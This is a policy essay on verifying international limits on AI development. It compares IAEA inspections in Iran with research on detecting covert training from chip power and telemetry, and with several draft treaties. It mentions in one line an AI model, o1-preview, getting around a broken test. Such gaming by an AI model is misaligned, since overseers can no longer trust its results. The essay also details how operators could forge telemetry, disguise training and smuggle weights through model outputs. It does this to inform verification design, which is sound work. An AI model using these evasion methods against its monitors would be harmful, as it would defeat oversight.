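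The IAEA reports that it cannot give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's uranium stockpile, although news reports often give 440.9 kilograms as the current amount. The bombing may have buried much of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some. Early in 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, so by November they had missed about seventeen checks.

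Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats think the plant is inside the Isfahan tunnel network. In February the IAEA had offered to start by reviewing the design information in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a tunnel. By September it had still not been able to review that information, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

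Since the war began in February, inspectors in Iran have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September. The station's reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, and it is one of the least suspicious nuclear facilities in the country.

On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He also said that Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged installations. Rebuilding them before inspectors return may erase evidence, much as the asphalt did at Parchin.

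### Stonewalling or self-defence

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of a deliberate "stonewalling strategy". They and the IAEA maintain that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot legally suspend it under any circumstances. The four countries add that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety obstacle now prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites.

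Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible" after the strikes. In November he argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state-run Press TV. The foreign ministry says the attacks caused what the Board calls non-compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). But the Board made its finding the day before the strikes began, about conduct going back to 2019, so Iran's reply can apply only to what it has withheld since the strikes.

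Iran also fears that inspectors' findings would guide further attacks. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it said it had no solid guarantee against this, because the United States sits on the Board and would learn whatever inspectors found. It also cited a US offer, open at the time, of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran nevertheless says it will resume full safeguards once conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

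The IAEA has the stronger legal case. The safeguards agreement has no clause that lets a state suspend inspections because it was attacked, and Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's claim that access is impossible is plausible for a collapsed tunnel, but the June 2025 attacks left 13 of its 22 declared facilities untouched, and most of those are also closed to inspectors. The damage also does not prevent Iran from reporting where its uranium is.

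The targeting argument is harder to dismiss because it also covers the undamaged sites and the missing report. Everyone knew where Natanz and Fordow, the main enrichment plants, were long before 2025, so inspectors' visits gave away little about their location. But if Iran told the IAEA where the surviving uranium is, it would in effect be telling the two governments most likely to bomb it. UNSCOM's experience makes that fear reasonable, although nothing public shows that IAEA inspectors picked targets in Iran. However, a government secretly moving uranium towards a bomb would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell the difference without an inspection.

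The fear that inspections could help an attacker would arise early at a state-owned AGI laboratory. Rivals could find the site from its power lines, but inspectors might learn which hall ran the newest model, where the backup generators stood and which engineers the project could not replace. A government that considered sabotage likely would want to keep this secret. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. An AI treaty could offer a partial remedy by protecting inspected sites in the same way. Such a promise would depend on relations between the parties, but Iran's case suggests that inspection without one may not survive a war.

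### When a stronger state refuses

Inspectors noticed something wrong in all three countries, using tools as simple as cotton wipes, import records and commercial satellite photographs. They reported it and declined to give assurance. But where they gained access, it was because governments had applied pressure or offered incentives: an embargo and an army on the border in Iraq, fuel oil and reactors in North Korea, and sanctions relief for access to Parchin in Iran. Pressure did not work reliably, and after two bombing campaigns and the return of sanctions, inspectors know less about Iran's uranium than they did before.

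These cases are also a skewed sample. Iraq had lost a war, North Korea had few allies, and Iran was already under heavy sanctions. Refusals by better-connected countries attract less attention. South Korea, an American ally, refused IAEA requests to visit a laser laboratory in the early 2000s. In 2004 it admitted that scientists there had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. Leniency was defensible because the quantities were trivial and South Korea had started to cooperate, but its alliances probably helped too.

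The United States or China would be in a stronger position to refuse inspectors than Iraq, North Korea or Iran. Either could veto a UN Security Council resolution, withstand sanctions that would cripple a smaller economy, and use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country in that position would have little to fear from an inspectorate's complaint unless the other was prepared to respond in a way that mattered to the refusing country, such as by halting its own disclosures or ending a limit on its own laboratory.

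## Measurements of what inspectors can detect on AI hardware

An inspectorate would have to measure AI chips while they are running, because a training run leaves no residue like the plutonium waste at Yongbyon. In 2026 several small research teams tested whether an outsider can tell what the chips are doing, and found that this is usually possible on a single chip. None of these teams measured a whole data centre, and in each experiment the same team built the detector and tried to evade it.

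### Recognising training from the power cable

Training and inference load a chip differently. In inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. Memory speed limits the update, so much of the chip's arithmetic circuitry is idle and the current briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. They ran 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers, and made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested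 on models it had not been trained on. Labelling every recording "training" would have scored 55 per cent. The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, but a chatbot spends much of its time generating answers, which loads the chip differently.

The two researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. They trained the detector on three strategies at a time and tested it on the one they had left out. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of the strategies, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule based on the dip in current during the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent. They added the rule to fix this weakness, so the higher figure is poor evidence of how well the detector would catch a new strategy.

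Evasion slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. A government with spare chips might accept a slowdown that a company racing its competitors might find prohibitive.

### Readings that the operator can forge

Nvidia chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Their detector distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It averaged 95.2 per cent against evasion strategies it had not seen, or 92.2 per cent when the tests included attackers who had studied its inner workings. In the worst case it caught 43 per cent.

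Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with this telemetry study and give 98.2 per cent as its average accuracy under evasion, but that figure is its accuracy over the whole collection. The comparison of the hardest cases is also uneven, because the attackers in the telemetry study knew the detector and the attackers in Gargiulo and Kulp's study did not. The outside probe may be more accurate, but these figures do not establish that.

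Both detectors would also produce many false alarms if inspectors acted on every reading. The telemetry detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips doing only permitted inference would produce roughly 300 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. Inspectors could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more training.

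The stronger argument for an outside probe is that, at a state-owned laboratory, the state runs the software on the host computer that collects the chip's readings and passes them on. The state could send invented numbers, or replay readings from a permitted job while the chip did something else. Improving the detector would not help, because it would still be analysing false data. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, add that a host with full privileges can reset or suppress the counters, and that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log.

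Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their result depends on three protections: a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, a cryptographic signature on each message, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Commercial AI chips do not yet offer such monitoring.

Monfared and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on the counters. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random puzzle that demands much of its computing power or memory, and times the reply. If the chip is secretly busy, the correct answer should arrive late. The puzzles use power and chip time. A late answer shows only that the chip was busy, and the team describes the measurements as indicators of use and does not offer them as proof.

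An outside probe bypasses the operator's software, but somebody has to install it on the operator's premises and protect it there. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require inspectors on site almost continuously.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A detector trained on known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried detecting departures from declared work. The operator declares what a chip will do, and inspectors record its supply current while it does that work. Afterwards, they check whether the chip's current departs from those recordings. The check needs no examples of training workloads, and hidden work can escape detection only if it closely resembles the declared work.

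Kimpson measured the electrical current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it ran a model with 168 million weights, tiny by today's standards. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

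The chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the last figure is compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference. Kimpson also did not test the strategy against which the two earlier detectors had performed worst.

The check's reliability depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left out a permitted activity, the check sometimes raised an almost constant alarm, which inspectors would at least notice. With a different threshold, the alarm stopped and the check missed every hidden episode. Including training in the reference also prevented the check from detecting training, with no sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to confirm that the alarm still worked. They would also need to record on several days, because a reference made in a few minutes on one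 day led the check to wrongly flag 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

Warhead inspectors have a similar problem in proving that their reference warhead is genuine, but a warhead design stays the same for decades. An AI laboratory would need a new recording whenever it changed the declared work enough to alter the electrical current.

Evidence is mixed on whether a detector developed at one site will work at another. Rahman and Tajdari trained a detector on eight of nine types of chip and found that it recognised undisguised workloads on the ninth at least 99 per cent of the time. Kimpson applied two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings. One labelled all ordinary prompt processing as training, and the other completely missed the best-hidden training run. Kimpson's equipment and workloads differed from those Gargiulo and Kulp used, as an inspectorate's would.

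### From one chip to a data centre

A large laboratory may have hundreds of thousands of chips, so putting a probe on each would require a great deal of foreign equipment. A meter on a rack or on the building's electricity supply would be easier to install and guard, but it would take perhaps ten readings a second and record only the combined power of many chips and jobs.

Large training runs are easier for inspectors to detect in one respect. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On a single busy A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4 per cent, because a chip working alone does not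 have to wait for others.

The detection results come from simulated power data. For training, the team adapted a published model that its creators could not test against real facilities, because operators keep those measurements private. The team wrote its own model of inference and has not checked it against real recordings. The detector identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, and gave false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run. These rates required a meter that took at least two readings a second.

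The team also tried eight evasion strategies. The most effective hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a simulated day the inspectors caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped this test however long the inspectors watched. When the team used the strategy to train a model of 30 million weights on one A100, the model needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same performance. If the same held for the largest models, a state could hide some of its runs by using about twice as many chips.

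Innocent activity can produce a similar rhythm. Bulk inference jobs may repeat at regular intervals, and the A100's power management created a slow oscillation. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to protect the electricity grid could also erase the signal. Inspectors would then want a meter between that equipment and the chips, which would bring their instruments closer to what the host wants to protect.

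The largest system measured had eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested four ways of disguising training across several chips and detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training, a higher rate than for most single-chip strategies. This is consistent with the idea that large training runs are harder to hide. However, the readings came from inside each chip, so the result does not confirm that a meter outside the building would work.

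### How much computing a power meter can miss

If a treaty allowed an AGI laboratory to conduct training runs up to a certain size, inspectors would need to know how much computing had taken place. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity supply puts some limit on the total. But the total is hard to estimate from energy use because the energy per operation depends on the number format and the data, both of which the operator controls.

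Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within that uncertainty:

largest hidden work = (declared work × range of its energy cost + range of background energy) ÷ energy cost of the cheapest hidden operation

In measurements on A100 chips, one operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the lowest-energy hidden operation used 0.51. Suppose the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The range in energy per operation then allows hidden work of 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 of capacity. Uncertainty about background power adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

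Even a perfect meter could therefore fail to rule out more hidden work than the chip could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed one because the chip runs faster in some number formats than in others. It is an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the evader. In a test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true maximum for this chip lies between 0.41 and this upper limit.

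Further information would tighten the limit, as the team's own estimates show. Each row assumes everything in the rows above it.

| What the inspectors can establish or assume | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a share of chip capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on their own chips, with the clock speed known | 0.34 |
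| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic AI workloads the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was busy throughout | 0.059 |

Inspectors could not use the lower rows today because they have no reliable way to observe the clock speed of a chip they do not control. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, under laboratory conditions, and have not extended the calculation to a whole facility. For now, inspectors could not enforce a treaty limit on the size of training runs with a power meter alone.

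### Recording what enters and leaves

An operator who trains a model in secret usually wants to use it somewhere else. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed recording all the data that passes through a cluster's outside connections without showing it to the inspectors:

1. A device on each connection turns the data into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal it.
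2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the calculation to check that the declared work really produced that data.

If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records would expose this with a probability of about 96 per cent.

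This design needs no processor that both sides trust, unlike an information barrier. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibres, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends and can check it but not change it. Network messages contain fields that must hold unpredictable numbers, and whoever chose those numbers could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule to limit what an operator could signal through their timing.

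Nobody has built the device. The team's software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Existing network equipment can do similar processing at the higher speed, so the gap looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental one.

The answers an AI model gives its users are a larger gap. Because results vary slightly between runs, the secure facility cannot reproduce every answer exactly, so each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the team's worst case, and software that made the answers exactly repeatable would lower this rate.

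The isolated laboratory that the Harrises recommend would have few outside connections, so the recording would be easier. But the design assumes that somebody also guards the building against hidden transmitters and portable drives. The design would not reveal a secret model that the government used only inside the laboratory.

### From detecting training to judging safety

The detectors identify a type of activity. None of these teams tried to tell whether a model was learning to fold proteins or to break into computers, and the current might look much the same for both. Kimpson's check also raised an alarm during a run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

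Some of the behaviour that most concerns safety inspectors occurs during inference. When o1-preview got around its broken test, a current probe would probably have recorded ordinary inference. A laboratory that ignored alarming test results would draw the same power as one that acted on them. These instruments are therefore best suited to safety rules that ban an activity, such as training in a hall reserved for inference.

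### Secrets in the signals

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or code. This is plausible at one reading per second, but signals can reveal information they do not directly contain, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test how much an analyst could reconstruct from the readings.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) shows that much of the text a language model processes can be reconstructed from its internal routing choices. The paper studies a common type of model that contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, picks 4 of 32 experts for each token at each of 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a second model to reconstruct the text from these choices. On new passages of 32 tokens,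 it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly.

There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, which is about 15 bits of information, so the choices across 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The information in the actual choices overlaps a good deal, so they carry less than 363 bits, but evidently still enough to identify the token.

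Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of the choices rather than extracting it from a power cable. Earlier researchers had inferred such choices from a chip's performance counters, and Nuriyev and Kulp think physical measurements could plausibly reveal them too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work that recovered the designs and weights of AI models from physical signals. Staff at a state laboratory might be typing classified material into the model, and an inspector's probe might reveal what they type.

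Instruments that take fewer readings should reduce the risk of leaking information. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. The simulated data-centre meter needed two readings a second. None of these teams measured how much less information the slower recordings would leak. A host would want to know this before agreeing to any of the instruments.

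The host could also insist that the recordings stay on site and that inspectors receive only an alarm. Both sides would then have to trust the processor that analysed the current, as they would with an information barrier.

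## Published proposals for international inspection of AI development

A current probe or a network recorder helps an inspectorate only if an agreement settles who installs it, what the laboratory must declare and what happens after an alarm. Several research groups have designed such agreements. Their proposals can show that a set of rules would be consistent with one another and roughly what they would require, but they are poor evidence of what states would accept, because no government has negotiated such an agreement.

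Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer the most complete proposal, a full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The treaty would stop progress, for decades if necessary, towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A state-owned AGI laboratory would have to give up most of its work, and inspectors would check that it had. The other main designs leave the rules to negotiators and focus on how states could verify compliance.

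### Finding the chips and keeping them in view

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to a building can often do without technology that is not ready yet. For example, a chip might one day prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. But the chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and a state that extracted the key could fake the location. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave.

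The draft treaty relies on this kind of access. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared site, though large data centres could stay where they are. The member would update its register of chips every 90 days and ask permission 14 days before moving any. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

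The limit of 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training, which are measured in operations (single calculations by a chip). The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban nearly all runs above 10²⁴.

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 working at half its top speed in a low-precision number format performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two more years of such progress, 16 chips could do in about 81 days (731 ÷ 9) what now takes them two years, so the draft also restricts research.

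Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering text questions. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but link each group to the outside through a cable that is fast enough for text but too slow for training updates. They would need to check the cables but not the code. But by the arithmetic above, one group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months, so slow cables would work better for enforcing a ban on much larger runs.

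Hidden chips are a separate problem. The MIRI team thinks intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Nobody has tested these judgments.

At a state-owned AGI laboratory, physical access may be harder to obtain than verification technology. The laboratory's security officers would probably rather accept a sealed device that sends out a single answer than admit a foreign inspector to the machine hall. Inspectors might then have to wait for the technology that physical access was supposed to replace.

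### Checking what the declared chips computed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that declared models came from the declared computing and had the required properties. They would also have to rule out other large-scale work at known data centres, and hidden data centres elsewhere. The paper proposes six layers of verification.

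| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Secure chips repeat some declared work, and sensors help show whether it accounts for the total | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
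| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can hardly check the findings |

Each layer is meant to be enough on its own if fully built. Baker and colleagues think states could start using the last three with little preparation. They expect a determined state could get around the first three until engineers solve a long list of problems. One of these is estimating how much computation a data centre can do with a given amount of electricity. The later measurements by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that such estimates are still very imprecise.

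Six layers would also protect less than expected if one precaution weakened several of them. Suppose a violation has a 40 per cent chance of escaping each of the three layers that depend on people. If those chances were independent, it would have a 6.4 per cent (0.4³) chance of escaping all three. But a state that vets its scientists' relatives and monitors their communications, as the Harrises recommend, discourages whistleblowers, makes interviews less candid and keeps foreign spies away. The chance of escaping all three layers could therefore be much closer to 40 per cent.

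Repeating declared work raises another difficulty, because whoever repeats it needs the model and the data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. Hardware at the laboratory produces a "commitment" for each piece of data, a short code that fixes the data without revealing it.
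2. The laboratory sends the data, code and model to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. The neutral data centre checks that they match the commitments.
4. It runs tests on them, including tests that the other state keeps secret.
5. The states receive the results, but neither sees the other's material.

The commitments could come from "confidential computing" features, which some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network, like the one Cankaya and colleagues later simulated. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices outside the chip within months, but that the whole system would take a few years. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

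Inspectors would still have to examine the laboratory's hardware and monitor it continuously, because staff could otherwise route work around the devices. The state would also have to send its model, in encrypted form, to a site that its rival had helped to build, which may be the hardest term for a laboratory to accept.

Inspectors can use these methods to establish which model they tested, but not whether the test was good. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage, and Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would reduce the risks. Safety inspectors would need to know both whether their tests are good and which rules reduce the risks.

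### Verifying limits on research

A treaty that limited only training would leave researchers free to find ways of doing more with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing banned research. Scher says that five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

One proposal is to station full-time auditors inside organisations likely to do banned research. The model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors enforce their own country's law, whereas foreign auditors at a state laboratory would have only the powers its government gave them.

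International search warrants would let inspectors search buildings, files and computers. To prevent abuse, each warrant might have to be approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. As a precedent, Scher cites the right to request a "challenge inspection" under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no country has ever used. An ordinary warrant works because the police will enter by force if the owner refuses, but they would be unlikely to force their way into their own government's laboratory on behalf of an inspectorate.

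Automated checks might reveal fewer secrets, because an AI system could read all of a laboratory's code and report only that a program contained a new training method. Inspectors would have to know that staff had submitted all the code and had not tricked the AI system. Inspectors could also check training runs on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which might expose secret research when somebody tried to use it at scale.

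Some AI research needs very little computing hardware. Scher reports that Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, studied the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. A cluster of eight H100s is half the size of the largest the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

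Barnett's finding does not mean that a small group could reach the frontier unnoticed. Developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. But this estimate applies to people who fear prosecution, and scientists breaking the treaty on their government's orders would have much less reason to fear it.

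Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do research themselves. A hidden project would then need chips but few people, so there would be hardly anyone who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

### Who decides, and what follows a violation

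The draft treaty's governing body would be an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate the monitoring and propose changes to the limits. The Council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run above 10²² operations in writing before it began, so a Chinese official could stop an American run. If the technical body could not tell whether chips were doing banned work, their owner would have to switch them off. That goes well beyond the IAEA's power to report that it "is not able to verify" something.

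These powers would be weaker at sites that matter to national security, where a state has most to hide. The draft allows more automated monitoring there and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues have armed forces and intelligence agencies in mind, but a government would surely ask for the same treatment for its AGI laboratory.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with as much as five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, and the article does not exclude the accused country from the decision, so the United States or China could apparently block any inspection on its own territory. The MIRI team modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting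 rule that makes chemical inspections hard to stop.

Penalties have the same weakness. The Council could require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, but it apparently could not penalize the United States or China unless the accused country agreed.

Individual members could act without the Council. If a member had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, it could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, normally after trying milder measures. The others would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The MIRI team argues that states would defend themselves anyway, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and help prevent misuse.

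But the team also points out that chips gathered at known sites are easier to disable. The register of chips could therefore serve as a list of targets, and Iran says it fears that others would use inspectors' findings in this way. The draft treaty would also give Washington and Beijing a formal right to everything the technical body learned, unfiltered. After the spying dispute in Iraq, by contrast, the Security Council tried to make inspectors more independent of governments.

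| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | International inspectors | States, using devices, staff and intelligence | States, partly through a joint data centre | A technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors |
| What the state declares | Chips, their locations and their work | Large-scale computing and the resulting models | Commitments to data, code and models | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and training above 10²² operations |
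| Access required | Visits, cameras and control of cables | Devices in or near the chips, and interviews | Inspection and constant monitoring of hardware | Continuous checks at declared sites, lighter at sensitive ones |
| How secrets are protected | Checks that need no code, or re-running on trusted computers | Confidential analysis and a narrow scope | The joint data centre releases only results | Supervised access, with no data leaving in inspectors' hands |
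| What follows a violation | Outside the study's scope | Several parties should approve any enforcement | Negotiators choose whether to build enforcement in | Sanctions, loss of hardware, sabotage or force |

### How hard it should be to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke bases the argument on states' incentives and does not measure the effect.

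Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built leading data centre took to construct. The MIRI team's draft treaty requires twelve months' notice. During that time, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it resumed the work. The team wants leaving to be difficult because one departure could restart the race. But a government facing those terms might stop complying instead of formally withdrawing.

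Russia's suspension of New START partly supports Finke's concern. But Russia did not use the treaty's ordinary withdrawal clause, so a state may not take an easy way out of a treaty even when it has one.

Finke also suggests that fear of AI could lead states to accept more intrusion. Fear of nuclear war had this effect, leading governments to admit IAEA inspectors whom they might otherwise have considered too expensive or too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. The nuclear record supports this only in part, because the five recognised nuclear powers never accepted comprehensive inspection.

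### When the government is the developer

Inspection plans often seem designed for private companies or civilian sites. This is a fair criticism of Scher, whose examples of declared organisations are companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, while governments appear as sponsors of secret projects. A publicly known government laboratory fits neither description. Similarly, the draft treaty requires each government to set up an agency that punishes researchers for banned work, but such an agency would have little effect if the same government had ordered the work.

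The objection applies less to the other designs. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will take part in the major AI projects and that the likely cheats are well-resourced governments. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which the owner could move to an undisclosed place after inspectors had verified them. These designs are meant to make verification work even if a state is dishonest, but the state would still have to agree to be verified.

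Governments could make that agreement easier by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The United States has instead put OpenAI's models at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Doubts about an "IAEA for AI"

Other critics doubt that any agency could control a technology that spreads so easily. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible. He argued that the most advanced work may be secret and that the technology has a great many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, and fits into many other systems.

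Supporters reply that inspectors should concentrate on chips, which are much harder to copy than software. The MIRI team notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors in AI chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine critical to producing them. This is a good answer to Kozyulin for the largest training runs, but it helps little with finished models or with experiments that need only eight chips.

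Even the chip-based approach may come too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature, including meters inside the chip that count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and installing them widely another four years. Chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms everywhere.

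To address fears of tampering, Ansari proposes requiring only that devices reveal it, as the IAEA's seals do. Engineers could meet that standard sooner, but it offers no protection unless governments respond when a device shows signs of tampering.

### Where diplomacy stands

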